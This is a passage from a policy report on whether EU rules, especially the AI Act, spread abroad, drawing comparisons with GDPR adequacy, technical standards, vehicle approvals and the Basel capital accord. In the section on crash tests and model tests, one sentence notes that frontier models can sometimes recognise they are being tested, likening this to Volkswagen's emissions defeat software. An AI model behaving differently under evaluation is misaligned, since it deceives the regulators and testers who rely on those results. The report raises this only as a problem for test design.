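2. The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the national data protection authorities, gives an opinion.
3. Representatives of the member states approve the decision.
4. The Commission adopts it.

Data can then flow to the country as freely as it does from France to Germany. The Commission must review the decision periodically and can withdraw it, so the country still has a reason not to weaken its law.

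Much of the bargaining takes place before the formal procedure begins. Japan's talks with the EU ended in July 2018 and the procedure began in September, according to SCL's *EU-Japan data adequacy decision adopted* (2019). The Commission adopted its adequacy decision on 23 January 2019, and Japan adopted an equivalent one for the EU at the same time.

Japan kept its own data protection law instead of adopting the GDPR, but added Supplementary Rules for data arriving from the EU. This meant a Japanese company could owe customers in the EU more protection than customers in Japan. The rules widened the definition of sensitive data, gave people rights over data that a company planned to delete within six months, and tightened the conditions for sending European data on to a third country. The Japanese government also gave assurances about police and intelligence access to the data and set up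 a complaints procedure for Europeans, according to Wired-Gov's *EC adopts adequacy decision on Japan* (2019).

Some of that gap soon closed. The European Commission's *first review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) found that Japan had moved parts of the Supplementary Rules into its general law, where they protected everyone's data. These included the rules on short-lived data and on consent to transfers abroad. Japan might have made these changes anyway, but the Commission clearly kept some influence over the details. After it questioned new Japanese rules on data with the names removed, Japan amended the Supplementary Rules in March 2023 to limit how companies could use such data.

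The review was less encouraging about enforcement. Japan's regulator had received no complaints under the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations of its own. According to its web page, the inquiry line meant to serve Europeans offered help only in Japanese.

### What adequacy was worth

*Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (2025) estimated that an adequacy decision raises digital trade between the country and the EU by 7–9% compared with other trade. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) estimated a gain of 6–14%. Countries with adequacy also traded more with one another, but this "club effect" disappeared when the researchers left out the United States.

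Few countries received these gains. By Duball's count, Brazil's adequacy decision in January 2026 was the seventeenth, and one of the others covers the European Patent Organisation, which isn't a country. Most of the countries that borrowed from the GDPR therefore never got one. Some presumably hoped to, but others must have had different reasons, so adequacy can't explain the whole spread of the GDPR.

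Even a large country can wait years. Brazil signed its data protection law in August 2018, but the Commission did not open the formal adequacy procedure until September 2025. The procedure then took less than five months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing decision on adequate level of protection*, and was part of a wider trade partnership with Latin American countries.

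### The missing reward in the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. If Brazil copied the Act word for word, a Brazilian developer selling a model in the EU would still have to give the AI Office the same documents and face the same fines. The Act does let testing bodies from outside the EU assess high-risk systems, but only if the EU has signed an agreement with their country.

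The difference arises because personal data leaves the EU, while foreign AI models enter it. Once data is on a server in Tokyo, its protection depends largely on Japanese law, so the EU has a good reason to examine that law and reward improvements. The Act applies to any AI model sold in the EU, whatever the law in the model's home country.

Some weaker incentives remain. Exporters may prefer one set of rules, and a government may want to please a trading partner. In a joint statement with Brazil's data protection authority, the European Commission (2026) described the adequacy arrangement as a basis for also working more closely on AI, but it promised nothing in return for an AI law. Norway, by contrast, is adopting the AI Act itself, as CEPA notes, because it belongs to the European Economic Area and takes on most single-market law in exchange for full access. No other country in the comparison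 below has that deal.

### AI laws and bills compared

Similar wording is weak evidence of copying, because the EU, the OECD and national governments have all been discussing risk and transparency for years. The last column therefore distinguishes resemblance from stronger evidence of copying.

| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Shares with the AI Act | Leaves out | Evidence of an EU source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
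| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems; transparency | Bans, compulsory outside audits, large fines | Borrowed vocabulary |
| Japan: AI promotion act | In force since 2025 | General aims | Penalties and most binding duties | Little |
| Vietnam: AI law | In force since March 2026 | Risk classes; labelling of AI content | Much of the detail, left to decrees | Similar structure |
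| Kazakhstan: AI law | In force since January 2026 | Risk classes; some banned uses | A separate regime for the most capable models | Similar structure |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate, still in the lower house | Risk classes; duties on providers and operators | Some high-risk duties, weakened in the Senate | Strong resemblance |
| Peru: Law 31814 | In force since 2023 | Risk classes; transparency; human oversight | Strong enforcement | Close resemblance to the EU draft |
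| Canada: AI and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Duties on "high-impact" systems | A list of banned uses | The government said it had sought alignment |
| California: SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety protocols and incident reports for frontier models | Copyright policies; access for outside evaluation | Weak |
| New York: RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Weak |

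South Korea's AI law uses terms similar to the EU's, but much of its substance is different. According to CEPA, developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the ministry, outside certification is optional, and officials mostly step in once the product is on sale. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the AI Act's ceiling for general-purpose models is at least 700 times as high. South Korea also paired its rules with tax breaks and research money for domestic AI companies.

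Brazil's AI bill is the most important attempt to follow the EU, but it has stalled. The Senate passed it in December 2024. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses reached a deal, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). A month later, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, Senado Notícias, 2026). It was still in the lower house on 5 November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

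The Brazilian bill also departs from its model, the AI Act, by going further on copyright. The senators' text would make AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted works, while the AI Act only requires a policy for complying with existing copyright law. In Europe, xAI refused to sign up to commitments on copyright.

Peru passed its AI law in July 2023, almost a year before the EU adopted its AI Act, so it can only have drawn on a draft. CEPA counts two Peruvian AI laws and seventeen bills that resemble the EU's rules, but reports that analysts doubt the country has the means to enforce them. In other countries, the EU text has influenced drafts more than finished laws. ITIF reports that Turkey's draft uses the EU's risk classes, and Greenleaf names Chile as another country following the Act.

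California and New York are the hardest to classify. American states have mostly legislated one use of AI at a time, such as chatbots or hiring, and Mayer Brown's *Global Privacy Watchlist* (2026) mentions laws on AI developers as only one of many kinds. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI resemble the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. But lawmakers in all three jurisdictions could have drawn on the leading companies' own safety frameworks, so the resemblance may owe more to the companies than to the EU.

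Most of the laws outside the United States adopted the AI Act's risk classes for finished systems, but few contain anything like the chapter on general-purpose models that the AI Office enforces. A country that copied only the risk classes, however faithfully, would have no counterpart for the Office to work with on frontier models.

### Whether the Act is worth copying

CEPA attributes the shortage of imitators mostly to the Act's text. The Act combines product audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes, and even EU lawyers struggle with it. It also makes companies pay for assessments and paperwork before they can sell a product, while Japan and the UK let them release it first and monitor it afterwards. The EU also acted before the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe had finished their work. Governments broadly agree that privacy needs protecting, but many expect AI to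 do more good than harm.

That finding looks slightly too pessimistic now that Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed their laws. CEPA itself said the mood could change if a scandal sent politicians looking for a ready-made law. Complexity probably isn't the main obstacle, since the GDPR is also long and difficult, and dozens of countries still borrowed the parts they wanted.

*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, argues that poorer countries should not copy EU rules wholesale. It favours light regulation and treats large technology companies mainly as sources of investment and jobs, sometimes relying on the companies' own estimates. It mainly objects that these countries adopt rules they had no part in writing and can't afford to enforce. Kenya's data protection authority reported a resource gap of 76%. Cape Verde's authority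 issued more than 1,300 permits for data transfers in 2022 and imposed no fines. In Brazil, the number of foreign sellers of privacy technology grew from zero to 17 in 2021, compared with four Brazilian ones.

The point about enforcement is good and would apply even more to AI, because testing a model takes scarcer skills than checking a privacy notice. The economic case is weaker. ITIF cites falls in output in South Africa and Indonesia between 2013 and 2018 as a cost of restricting data flows, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018. ITIF also says the GDPR requires companies to keep data in the country, but the GDPR allows transfers abroad under conditions.

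There is also evidence that copying can increase exports. In *International regulatory cooperation and services trade*, Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026) estimated that obtaining adequacy raised exports of services deliverable online to other countries with adequacy by about 28% for Argentina and 11% for Uruguay, though the full effect could take five years or more. The two countries' reforms also helped their neighbours develop data protection standards. These results count against the claim that copying always harms poorer countries, but they don't much strengthen the case for copying the AI Act, which doesn't offer the reward that produced the gains.

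Almada and Radu worry about the opposite problem, that copying the Act would spread too little protection. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law, which treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This approach works for a toaster that might catch fire but works badly for a hiring program that marks down one group of applicants very slightly, because each rejection looks minor even though thousands of them can shut people out of a profession. The Act also leaves much of its interpretation to companies and private standards bodies, which have little experience of deciding what a right requires.

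Most other countries aren't bound by the limits on the EU's powers, so by copying the Act they would take on a compromise they don't need. Almada and Radu thought this compromise was less likely to spread through copied laws than through companies, because a parliament can add what is missing. Brazil's senators, for example, added the right for people affected by AI systems to contest decisions and have a person review them. Within the EU, the GDPR and other laws fill some of the same gap. A country with weak privacy law and few experts would be more likely to import the product rules alone.

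*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, makes a similar point about deliberate misuse. Elcano checked the Act against nine kinds of malicious use and found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. It found partial coverage of four, including fraud and cyberattacks, and almost no coverage of biological and chemical weapons, deliberately created rogue AIs, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power. Many of these gaps were intentional, because other EU or national laws already cover many of these harms. But a foreign government that copies the Act doesn't get those other laws. Elcano therefore advises the EU to tell its partners openly that the Act can't be exported in its current form.

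This criticism of the rules for general-purpose models is somewhat harsh. The Code of Practice covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, and most countries already ban biological weapons. But the Code is separate from the Act, so a parliament that copied only the Act would get a broad duty to reduce systemic risk without the detail that makes it usable.

### A model that postponed its own rules

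The EU then used the Digital Omnibus to delay the Act's high-risk duties, the part that other countries had mostly imitated. As a result, South Korea's duties for high-impact systems took effect almost two years before the EU's. While the delay was still a proposal, Elcano warned that it would postpone the real test of the Act as a model and make the Act look less effective.

Few governments, if any, seem to have changed course because of the EU's delay. Canada's bill had lapsed ten months before the Commission proposed the delay. Brazil's bill was already stuck in the lower house by then, and the reasons given for its later postponements were an election and a disagreement between the two houses. Still, opponents of such bills can now easily ask why Brazil should impose duties that Europe considers unready.

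A country that copied the high-risk chapter today would adopt requirements that nobody has yet enforced, and its companies would wait for the same late technical standards as European companies. The GDPR is also becoming a less settled model, since IAPP reports that the Commission has proposed significant reforms to it.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on time, so foreign lawmakers can at least watch the AI Office enforce them. California has most of the leading developers within its reach and doesn't need the EU's example to regulate them. A country without such a developer could regulate imported models, as the EU mostly does, but its market would have to be valuable enough that OpenAI or Google wouldn't withhold their models.

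## Technical standards: vehicles, and the detail behind the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but gives no figure for either. Committees of engineers and other experts have to work out what these terms mean in practice. The standards they write can be used in more places than the law, because a company in Brazil can follow one even if Brazil has not copied the Act. Standards bodies already work across borders, so Europeans can write common rules with other countries instead of waiting for them to copy European ones.

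### From a legal duty to a harmonised standard

The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission, which in May 2023 asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. (CENELEC handles electrical technology and CEN most other subjects.) The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

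JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, drafts the standards. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society groups, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the text. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which duty in the Act.

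The citation creates the presumption of conformity. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the cited standard on quality management. A regulator must then presume that the company meets the Act's quality management duties, unless it can prove otherwise. The presumption doesn't cover duties that the standard leaves out, such as those on data. A company can use its own method instead, but then it has to show that it meets the duties.

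This gives the committee a lot of influence over what the law means, and outsiders can't easily follow its work. The Commission told a complainant that only participants could see the committee's minutes, citing data protection and copyright. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In an earlier letter, the Ombudsman had asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with "common specifications" of its own.

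### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

CEN signed the Vienna Agreement with ISO in 1991. CENELEC has a similar agreement with IEC, ISO's electrical counterpart, which they renewed as the Frankfurt Agreement in 2016. Under both agreements, European and international committees can develop a text together. Their members vote on it in parallel, and if both votes succeed, the same text becomes a European and an international standard.

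ISO leads joint projects by default, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026). CEN can lead only if a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from outside CEN agree. ISO gives each country one vote and CEN has 34 national members, so without this rule the Europeans might often win the lead by numbers alone. Standards bodies outside Europe can also comment on CEN's own drafts, and CEN has to tell them how it handled their comments. An American or Chinese expert can therefore influence a text that supports European law.

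Europe adopts more finished texts from ISO than it supplies. In 2025 CEN adopted 62 existing ISO publications, while ISO adopted only nine from CEN. But ISO also published 375 documents jointly with CEN, a quarter of ISO's output that year. Europeans have a much better chance of shaping international standards through this joint work, although the figures don't show whose ideas prevailed in it.

CEN and ISO have a way to separate the method in a joint standard from the EU law it supports. The drafts include an annex on EU law, which CEN keeps at publication and ISO drops. A Japanese manufacturer can then buy the same technical instructions without the annex. However, only 28.5% of the harmonised standards that CEN has offered for citation are identical to ISO texts or based on them. Alignment is much higher in electrical technology, where about 80% of all CENELEC standards are identical to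 IEC publications or based on them, according to CEN-CENELEC.

If the two sides can't agree, they can write separate standards. This has happened with some of the most important standards for the AI Act.

### Quality management at both levels

In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. JTC 21 considered adopting it, but by August 2024 the committee's list of projects included a note that the Commission would not harmonise it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reproduces the list. The committee started a separate European standard on quality management. It also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context".

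The main disagreement was about whose risks count. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. If hiring software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, the employer might face a lawsuit, a risk it could decide to accept. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants matters even if nobody sues.

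ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves out several things that Article 17 of the Act requires. BSI (2026), the British standards body, found nothing in it on a strategy for legal compliance, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The standard has controls for managing data, but companies can choose which to apply.

In the October 2025 draft of the European text, EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), "quality" means compliance with all the duties that the Act places on providers. One annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights an AI system might affect. Another matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows the international standard can see what work it can reuse.

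The split was far from complete. JTC 21 adopted the international standards on AI vocabulary and on machine-learning systems, whose editors worked for IBM and Microsoft. Adam Leon Smith edited both the European quality management standard and an international one on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Smith described the quality standard as "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, but the people who write European and international standards often know each other well or are the same people.

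EN 18286 will also become a national standard in some countries outside the EU. All 34 members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt European standards unchanged, and seven of them, including the British, Swiss and Turkish bodies, are from outside the EU. Following the standard in those seven countries is voluntary and gives no presumption of meeting local law. It may be hard to promote beyond Europe, because the features that make it useful under Article 17 matter little in countries without an equivalent requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 suits companies anywhere, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity in the EU.

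### One standard cited, and the rest late

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything". That claim is somewhat overstated, because the standard covers only one of the ten areas and the duties it supports were still more than a year from applying. Standards for the other nine areas were still in development in late October. JTC 21 had missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025.

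The committee had to start before it knew exactly what the law would require, because the request came a year before the EU adopted the Act. JRC also reported that members found it hard to agree on which new projects to start and how much each should cover. Existing ISO and IEC work could have saved time, but much of it had the wrong purpose. Too much of the drafting also fell to a few people. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the committee had a health and safety paper with tips for experts suffering from stress.

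In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure, to let some of the delayed drafts skip the final vote if the earlier consultation and ballot went well. The committee deals with any comments from that stage in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but companies may have to build their procedures around a text that the committee already plans to revise.

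None of these standards covers the duties of general-purpose model providers, the part of the Act that matters most for the AI Office's influence abroad. By October 2026 the European Commission hadn't requested standards for those duties. It points companies to the Code of Practice, which serves a similar purpose but doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. The first cited standard for high-risk AI arrived 41 months after the request. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a first standard for general-purpose models in mid-2030, when the models it was written for would be long out of date. The Code is easier to revise, but it's an EU document with no built-in route to becoming an international one.

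### How vehicle approvals spread

Car regulators turned a European arrangement into a much wider one. In 1958 European countries made an agreement under the UN Economic Commission for Europe, a regional body in Geneva, so that manufacturers wouldn't need a separate approval for the same part in every country. A manufacturer submits a headlamp, for example, to one government's approval authority. If the headlamp passes the tests in the relevant UN Regulation, it gets a mark with the letter E and the number of the approving country (4 is the Netherlands). Every other member that applies the same Regulation must accept the approval.

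Joining was easier because members can choose which Regulations to apply. A country can join for headlamps and brakes without accepting everything else. The agreement also began with parts and added subjects over decades, and its members started recognising approvals that cover much of a whole car only in 2018.

A revision in 1995 opened the agreement to countries outside the UN commission's region. The EU and Japan joined in 1998, and Australia, South Africa and South Korea followed over the next few years. The working party that writes the Regulations was set up in 1952 and became the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in 2000. The new name reflected an expansion beyond the region that had already begun when Japan joined.

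The United States stayed out because American manufacturers certify their own cars, which leaves no prior government approval for another country to recognise. The government tests some cars once they are on sale and can order recalls. A separate agreement in 1998 let the United States and others write common technical rules without changing this system.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
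| Members | About 60 | About 40 |
| Examples | EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia | United States, Canada, China, India, and also the EU and Japan |
| How members adopt a rule | Four-fifths majority | Consensus |
| What a member must do | Accept other members' approvals under the Regulations it applies | Start its domestic procedure for adopting a rule it voted for, with no duty to finish |
| Rules so far | More than 160 | More than 20 |

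The 1998 Agreement has been less productive, but it keeps the United States and China working with the EU on vehicle rules. AI regulation may need a similar division. California's frontier AI law, for instance, has no approval stage, so the AI Office could agree with California on how to run a test long before either could recognise the other's decisions.

In 2009 the EU also gave up some control over vehicle safety rules by passing a regulation that replaced many of its own directives with references to the UN's rules. It still has great influence over those rules because it casts its member states' votes as a bloc, but it needs other countries' support to change them. In AI quality management, by contrast, the Commission wanted a text that followed the EU's own law.

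The strongest attraction of the UN Regulations was probably financial. If Japan applies a UN Regulation, a Japanese carmaker can get an approval at home and sell in Europe without repeating the tests. The AI Act offers foreign developers nothing comparable.

### Crash tests and model tests

A vehicle approval is worth recognising abroad because the test is specific. In the UN's frontal crash test, a car hits a deformable barrier at 56 km/h, with 40% of the car's width overlapping the barrier. Instruments in the dummies measure the forces on the head and chest, which are checked against fixed limits. A competent laboratory in Japan should therefore reach much the same result as one in Spain.

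AI standards mostly can't set precise tests and thresholds yet. The JRC concluded that it may not be possible to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to prescribe how to measure robustness. Instead, it wanted standards to specify how a provider should choose and justify its own tests. JTC 21 wrote in its list of projects that "not much more content is available" on the robustness of neural networks, because the subject was still at the frontier of research. That was in 2024, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official standards portal, still listed European and international standards for testing AI, evaluating language systems and evaluating computer vision as unfinished in July 2026.

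EN 18286 avoids the problem by regulating the company's procedures. This is useful, but two developers could both follow the standard and one could still release a much less safe model than the other. A foreign regulator who accepted their certificates would know that each developer had a process for finding dangers, but would know little about what each had found.

Frontier models are particularly difficult to test because a dangerous ability may appear only when a skilled tester looks for it. If one tester fails to make a model help with a cyberattack, a more skilled one might still succeed. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The cars contained software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. They passed in Europe, and under mutual recognition other European countries accepted these flawed approvals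 just as they accepted sound ones. The fraud came out in 2015 after tests in the United States.

But regulators can act before every AI test works as well as a crash test. The UN's 2020 Regulation on automated lane-keeping combines track and road tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, because no set of tests could cover everything that happens on a motorway. AI standards could also start with narrower matters, such as vocabulary, what a log should record and what an incident report should contain. ISO and IEC are already working on the last of these. Shared test methods for dangerous abilities will take longer, though government institutes have begun testing models jointly.

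### Learning by revision

The unfinished standards fit the argument in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) that the Act works less as a finished rule for export than as one experiment among many. The idea comes from the political theorists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In their "experimentalist governance", several jurisdictions face the same problem and none knows the best solution, so each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what works. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ.

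Crum's evidence comes mostly from the Act's design. Apart from its bans and a few duties such as notices and registration, the Act mainly sets out procedures and leaves the details to standards bodies and drafters of codes, who learn from colleagues and markets abroad. The Act also tries two methods at once, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models. The EU could shift its effort to the models if controlling them turns out to remove most of the danger in the products built on them, or to the products if supervising those works better.

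Crum also expected the AI market to be too fragmented for a strong Brussels effect, since companies can easily adapt an AI product to each country. That is true of many applications but much less true of frontier models. With those models, companies may spread European rules to other countries even if the EU regards those rules as provisional.

Events since 2025 support Crum on revision more than on shared learning. The EU amended the Act within two years, largely because its standards and national authorities weren't ready. Learning from other countries' rules played little part. The history of EN 18286 is also mixed, since European drafters studied the international standard and kept a link to it but wrote their own. Experimentalism also depends on comparing results, and the EU has none yet from its high-risk duties, which it postponed. South Korea's equivalent duties are already in force,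 so for a while European officials may have more to learn from South Korean officials than to teach them.

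## Agreements among a few regulators: banks, medicines and AI testing

Regulators who can't get a large group to agree can start with one or two counterparts and let others decide whether to join. Bank regulators in the United States and Britain agreed on a common rule in January 1987. Ten other countries joined them within eighteen months, and more than a hundred eventually adopted the rule, though nothing obliged them to. Medicines regulators also started with a small group, but they moved more slowly and used less pressure. AI regulators are taking the same approach and have so far produced joint tests and declarations.

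### Twelve years of talk about bank capital

Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed from depositors and others. The rest is its capital, which belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. But capital is expensive. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) gives the example of two banks with $100 in assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If shareholders in both want a return of 50%, the safer bank has to earn $2.50 and the riskier one only $1.25, so the riskier bank can charge less for its loans. If one government makes its banks hold more capital, they may therefore lose business to banks in other countries.

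The central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee in late 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted markets abroad. Its first agreement only settled how countries should share the supervision of banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, hosts the committee.)

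A common rule on capital was much harder, because the members didn't agree on what capital was. In 1983 the committee sorted everything that any member counted as capital into five tiers. Only the top tier, made up mainly of share capital and published reserves, counted in every country. The tiers let supervisors compare banks across borders, but didn't commit any member to a minimum level of capital.

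The US Congress pressed for a minimum capital requirement. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, by the early 1980s the nine largest American banks had lent the equivalent of 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then couldn't service their debts. Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to these countries, but wanted stricter capital rules for American banks in return. The banks replied that stricter rules would let their Japanese rivals take their customers. American banks had to hold capital worth at least 6% of their assets and Japanese banks only about 2%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*. Congress therefore told the regulators to seek an international agreement.

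Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, took this request to the Basel Committee in 1984. The other members were lukewarm but agreed to study the matter. In January 1986 the American regulators proposed a stricter rule for their own banks anyway, borrowing the European practice of weighting each asset by its risk, and the banks protested again.

### The agreement of January 1987

The Americans then looked for a single ally and found the Bank of England. London's banks were also losing business to Japanese ones, and the Bank wanted a way to deal with new financial products that didn't show up on balance sheets. It also disliked the capital standard that the European Community, the EU's predecessor, was developing, and a deal with Washington was a good way to counter it. Britain was a member of the Community, so it was going outside Europe to get around a European rule.

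British and American regulators needed only about three months to agree on proposals for a common measure of capital adequacy, which the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) announced on 8 January 1987. They had disagreed about what to count as capital. The Americans accepted some convertible bonds that the British didn't, while the British accepted some preferred shares that the Americans rejected. They agreed to count traditional capital without limit and the disputed kinds up to a cap.

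Japanese banks did more than a third of the world's international lending, and most of it depended on access to New York and London. Their bankers complained that the Anglo-American agreement was meant to slow them down, but they also took it as a threat to shut them out of both cities, which would have wrecked their foreign business. The banks began raising large amounts of new capital in April 1987, before Japan had agreed to anything. Germany and France also accepted the agreement's framework with minor changes, reportedly because they worried that their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London (Simmons 2001, in *The International Politics of Harmonization*).

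Japan was too important to overrule, and it won one large concession. Its banks owned huge numbers of shares bought long before at much lower prices, and they wanted to count 70% of the unrealised gains as capital. Most of the other members objected that share prices were too volatile. Japan's Ministry of Finance pointed out that the credit rating agency Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its highest grade, while several American banks that would score better under the proposed formula had far lower ratings. In September 1987 the three countries settled on 45%. The committee published its proposals that December and the final Basel Accord in July 1988.

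### One calculation under the 8% rule

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) required internationally active banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of this had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. Peter Cooke, the committee's chairman at the time, described the 8% figure as more or less a guess, but it was close to what the better-capitalised banks already held.

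Under the risk weights, a bank needs little or no capital for a safe asset. The table applies the weights to an invented bank with assets of 1,000 million dollars.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and bonds of OECD governments | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Loans to companies | 300 | 100% | 300 |
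| Total | 1,000 | | 490 |

The bank needs capital of 8% of $490 million, or $39.2 million, of which at least $19.6 million must be core capital. If it has only $30 million, its ratio is 30 ÷ 490, or 6.1%. It can raise another $9.2 million or reduce its weighted assets to $375 million, for example by selling $115 million of company loans and buying government bonds with the money.

Any supervisor could do this sum from a bank's accounts, which made the rule easy to copy. Its simplicity also let banks get around it. Loans to a solid company and to a heavily indebted start-up both had a weight of 100%, but the start-up paid more interest. Oatley argued that banks therefore moved towards riskier loans within each category. They also repackaged their best loans as securities and moved them off their balance sheets, so the remaining loans were worse than the ratio suggested. The Federal Reserve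 estimated that securities used to lower capital requirements in this way amounted to more than 25% of total assets at the ten largest American banks.

The concession that brought in Japan, the committee's most important outsider, caused a different problem because it weakened the rule where Japan was most exposed. If a bank bought shares for $100 million and they are now worth $300 million, it can count 45% of the $200 million gain, or $90 million, as capital, as long as it has at least as much core capital. If the shares then fall to $150 million, the gain shrinks to $50 million and only $22.5 million counts. The bank has lost $67.5 million of capital, enough to support about $840 million in company loans. Japanese share prices fell by about half after 1989, and the banks' capital shrank just as their loans were going bad.

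### More than a hundred countries

The committee's members had only declared that they intended to apply the Accord, which wasn't a treaty and had no inspectors or penalties. The committee sent the text to supervisors around the world and encouraged them to adopt it, and most did. Quillin put the number at more than 100 countries by the late 1990s. Simmons cited a 1994 survey of 129 countries in which all had some capital requirement and 92% reported using risk weights like Basel's. The European Community, which had been preparing its own ratio, worked to keep it consistent with the Accord.

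Banks lend to one another constantly and can't easily see what is on each other's books. Once the main financial centres had a standard, a bank from a country without it looked like a riskier partner. In 1995 Bernard Fraser, the governor of Australia's central bank, described considerable market pressure to follow the leaders. The pressure was strong enough that Indonesia began phasing in the 8% ratio after the Asian financial crisis, even though recapitalising its banks was expected to cost nearly 15% of national income. The IMF encouraged such reforms, but Simmons judged that market pressure had mattered far more.

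In poorer countries, both regulators and banks wanted to impress foreigners. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) attributes these countries' convergence to reputation with investors and other regulators, ideas from international policy circles, and politicians' search for foreign capital. A government could act on any of these motives without enforcing the rule strictly, and Simmons acknowledged that the survey figures might be exaggerated. The Basel Committee started checking its members' rules systematically only in 2012, long after it had expanded beyond the original twelve countries. It now has members from 28 jurisdictions.

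### A shared problem or shifted costs

Kapstein saw the Accord as solving a problem that all the regulators shared. Each wanted safer banks but feared that its own banks would lose business if it acted alone. Growing shared knowledge about bank risk, changes in the market, and leadership by the United States and Britain allowed them to act together.

In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Oatley and Nabors argued that there were no joint gains. In their account, American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry about reckless lending without making American banks pay for it, so they used an international rule to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Japan agreed, they argued, only because the United States had used its financial power to make the old arrangement unavailable.

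The lobbying in Washington supports this account, but Japan's behaviour fits it less well. The Ministry of Finance tried to put a capital requirement into law in 1981, but the banks persuaded the ruling party to remove it. The ministry then used the Basel talks to get the requirement it had failed to get at home, and leaked selected information about the talks to frighten banks into raising capital. The banks were broadly satisfied with the 45% compromise, at least while share prices were rising. So some in Japan did lose, but it isn't clear that the regulators did.

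Simmons's explanation fits most of this evidence. A dominant financial centre changes its rules for its own reasons, and other countries then have to choose under new conditions. Following may be the best choice left, even for a country that would have preferred no change. For Japan, joining the Accord was clearly better than staying outside it after January 1987, but may have been worse than the situation in 1986.

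Little of this success came from persuasion, which is uncomfortable for a regulator hoping to repeat it. The committee spent twelve years sharing knowledge, which gave it the risk weights and capital tiers that the final deal needed, but the holdouts joined once staying out became expensive.

### Medicines: three regions and their drug companies

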